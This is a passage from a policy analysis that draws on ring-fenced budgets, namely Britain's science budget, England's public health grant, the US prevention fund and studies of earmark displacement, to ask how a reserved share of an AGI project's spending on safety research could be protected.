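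Most of that cut never took effect. *Support for science* (Danby, 2016) quotes an assessment by Graeme Reid, a science policy professor, that ministers announced one new facility after another until capital spending was about 20 percent higher in cash terms than in 2010. Reid thought that scientists had accepted closer ties to political priorities in return for the money. By 2015, CaSE's main complaint was that nobody could plan around money announced piecemeal.

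The next government promised to protect the ring-fenced budget against inflation. In January 2016 the business secretary, Sajid Javid, told a committee of MPs that the budget was protected only if it included a new fund for research on problems in developing countries. The fund was worth about £500 million in its final year and also counted toward Britain's foreign aid target. Javid confirmed that the settlement was flat in cash terms without the fund, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The science budget and the Spending Review* (2016).

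Scientists still did better than most. They had feared cuts of 20 or 30 percent in 2010, and the ring-fence let research bodies keep whatever they saved through efficiency. In the 2015 review, Javid's department as a whole took a 17 percent cut. The ring-fence probably helped, although a government that wanted to protect science might have done so without one.

### England's public health grant

English councils took over many public health services in 2013, including help for smokers, drug treatment and sexual health clinics. The government pays for them with a ring-fenced grant that has a firmer legal basis than the science budget. A 2003 law lets ministers attach conditions to the grant. Councils must account for the money and can lose it if they break the conditions, but the conditions don't require ministers to maintain the size of the grant.

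In June 2015, two months into the financial year, the Treasury told the health department to save £200 million from the public health grant. The Department of Health asked councils how to spread the cut, then took 6.19 percent from each. The Local Government Association's *Public Health Funding* says the Treasury justified this by pointing to money that councils hadn't spent. Most of those councils had been saving it to build up services over several years. A new safety program that hired carefully could lose money for the same reason.

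The public health grant fell by 26 percent per person after inflation between 2015/16 and 2025/26, while NHS spending rose, according to the Health Foundation's *Investing in the public health grant* (2025). The foundation estimates that sexual health services had the largest cut, at 32 percent. It also cites research that public health programs produce a year of good health for about £3,800, compared with £13,500 for NHS treatment, so the cuts probably didn't reflect poor results. Prevention is easier to cut because nobody can identify the people who become ill as a result. Safety research has the same weakness, since its best result is preventing an accident.

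In 2026/27 the public health grant rose from £3.9 billion to £4.4 billion, mostly because ministers moved existing funds for smoking and drug services into it, as the King's Fund's *Measuring a moving target* explains. Those services now have guaranteed minimums that together take up more than a quarter of the grant. The health department judges whether councils comply by the "primary purpose" of their spending, according to *Public health ring-fenced grant financial year 2026 to 2027* (2026). Each council's finance chief and director of public health must both certify the accounts. An AGI project could similarly require both its head of safety research and its finance office to sign the compute report.

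The directors have needed a power like this. In *Making the case for investment in public health*, one director described the council and the health service as "potential poachers of our pie". Another felt that council officials assumed the grant would pay for services the council could no longer afford.

### Whether reserved money adds to the total

An agency can spend a reserved share entirely on its intended purpose and still do no more of that work than before, if it cuts its existing spending on the same purpose. Suppose a government spends $200 million on AI safety and then reserves $250 million for it. If it moves the original $200 million elsewhere, safety spending rises by only $50 million, even though the accounts show full compliance.

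*Commissioning for health improvement following the 2012 health and social care reforms* (Gadsby, Peckham and colleagues, 2017) found that most of the English councils surveyed had used public health money to invest in other departments, often in services that would otherwise have been cut. Some of those services may have done as much for health as public health clinics did, but the money was replacing old spending.

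The American prevention fund shows a similar pattern. From 2011 to 2023 it supplied between 7 and 13 percent of the core budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency. Adjusted for inflation, that budget never rose above its 2010 level. In 2023 the fund paid for 61 percent of the CDC's immunization program. Public health groups say Congress used the fund to replace ordinary appropriations. The figures fit that account, but they would look the same if Congress had planned to cut the CDC's budget and the fund had prevented the cut.

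Studies with better comparisons find that displacement is common but often partial. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (William Evans and Ping Zhang, 2007) found that in American states that earmark lottery profits for schools, at least half of each dollar, but not all of it, became additional school spending. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Chunling Lu and colleagues, 2010) estimated that governments cut their own health spending by $0.43 to $1.14 for every dollar of health aid they received. Scott Wallsten (2000) found that small business research awards replaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar, though his data came from the program's early years.

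A new AGI project would have no earlier safety spending to displace, but Congress might cut CAISI's testing or NSF's grants because the project seemed to cover safety. A clause could require total federal spending on AI safety, excluding the project's share, to stay above its earlier level. Similarly, the prevention fund's money was supposed to raise spending above the 2008 level. A fixed baseline gets easier to meet as prices rise, even if no more work is done, so the clause should adjust it for inflation.

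### What protected the shares and what wore them down

| Reservation | Basis in law | Main defenders | Separate office | Reporting | What wore it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genome ethics, 5% | Statute with no expiry date | Ethics researchers | A program inside the genome institute | Certificate to Congress if good proposals run short | Loss of its policy group, a narrower base |
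| Small business, 3.2% | Statute that expires | Thousands of companies | Offices in each agency | Yearly report to Congress | Expiry, agencies' underspending |
| AIDS research, 10% | None, only budget guidance | Patients and researchers | Office of AIDS Research | Yearly research plan | Comparison with other diseases |
| Prevention fund | Permanent appropriation | Health groups | None | Public list of awards | Cuts to pay for other laws, diversion to insurance |
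| British science budget | None, a Treasury condition | Scientists and universities | Research councils | Published allocations | Inflation, exclusion of capital |
| English public health grant | Statute on use, not on the amount | Councils and health charities | Director of public health in each council | Certified yearly accounts | Shrinking total, councils' other needs |

Six cases are too few to show which protection matters most, because the four kinds of protection can be present or absent in 16 combinations and the programs also differ in size, country and purpose. The prevention fund lost nearly half its money despite a permanent appropriation, while the AIDS share lasted about 25 years on informal guidance. A statute is therefore not always necessary or sufficient, but these cases can't show how much one usually helps. The comparison between NIH and the Energy Department controls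 for more differences than the others do, but it is only one pair.

These six cases are also well known partly because they lasted or were fought over. An agency that quietly dropped a reserved share after two years would have left little to study, so the typical reservation may do worse than these did. The percentages were also small. Losing 5 percent of the budget was a minor annoyance to genome scientists, but losing a quarter or a third would give capability teams a much stronger reason to fight the rule or redefine what counts as safety. The largest of the three American percentages is the one that ended, though with only three cases that could be a coincidence.
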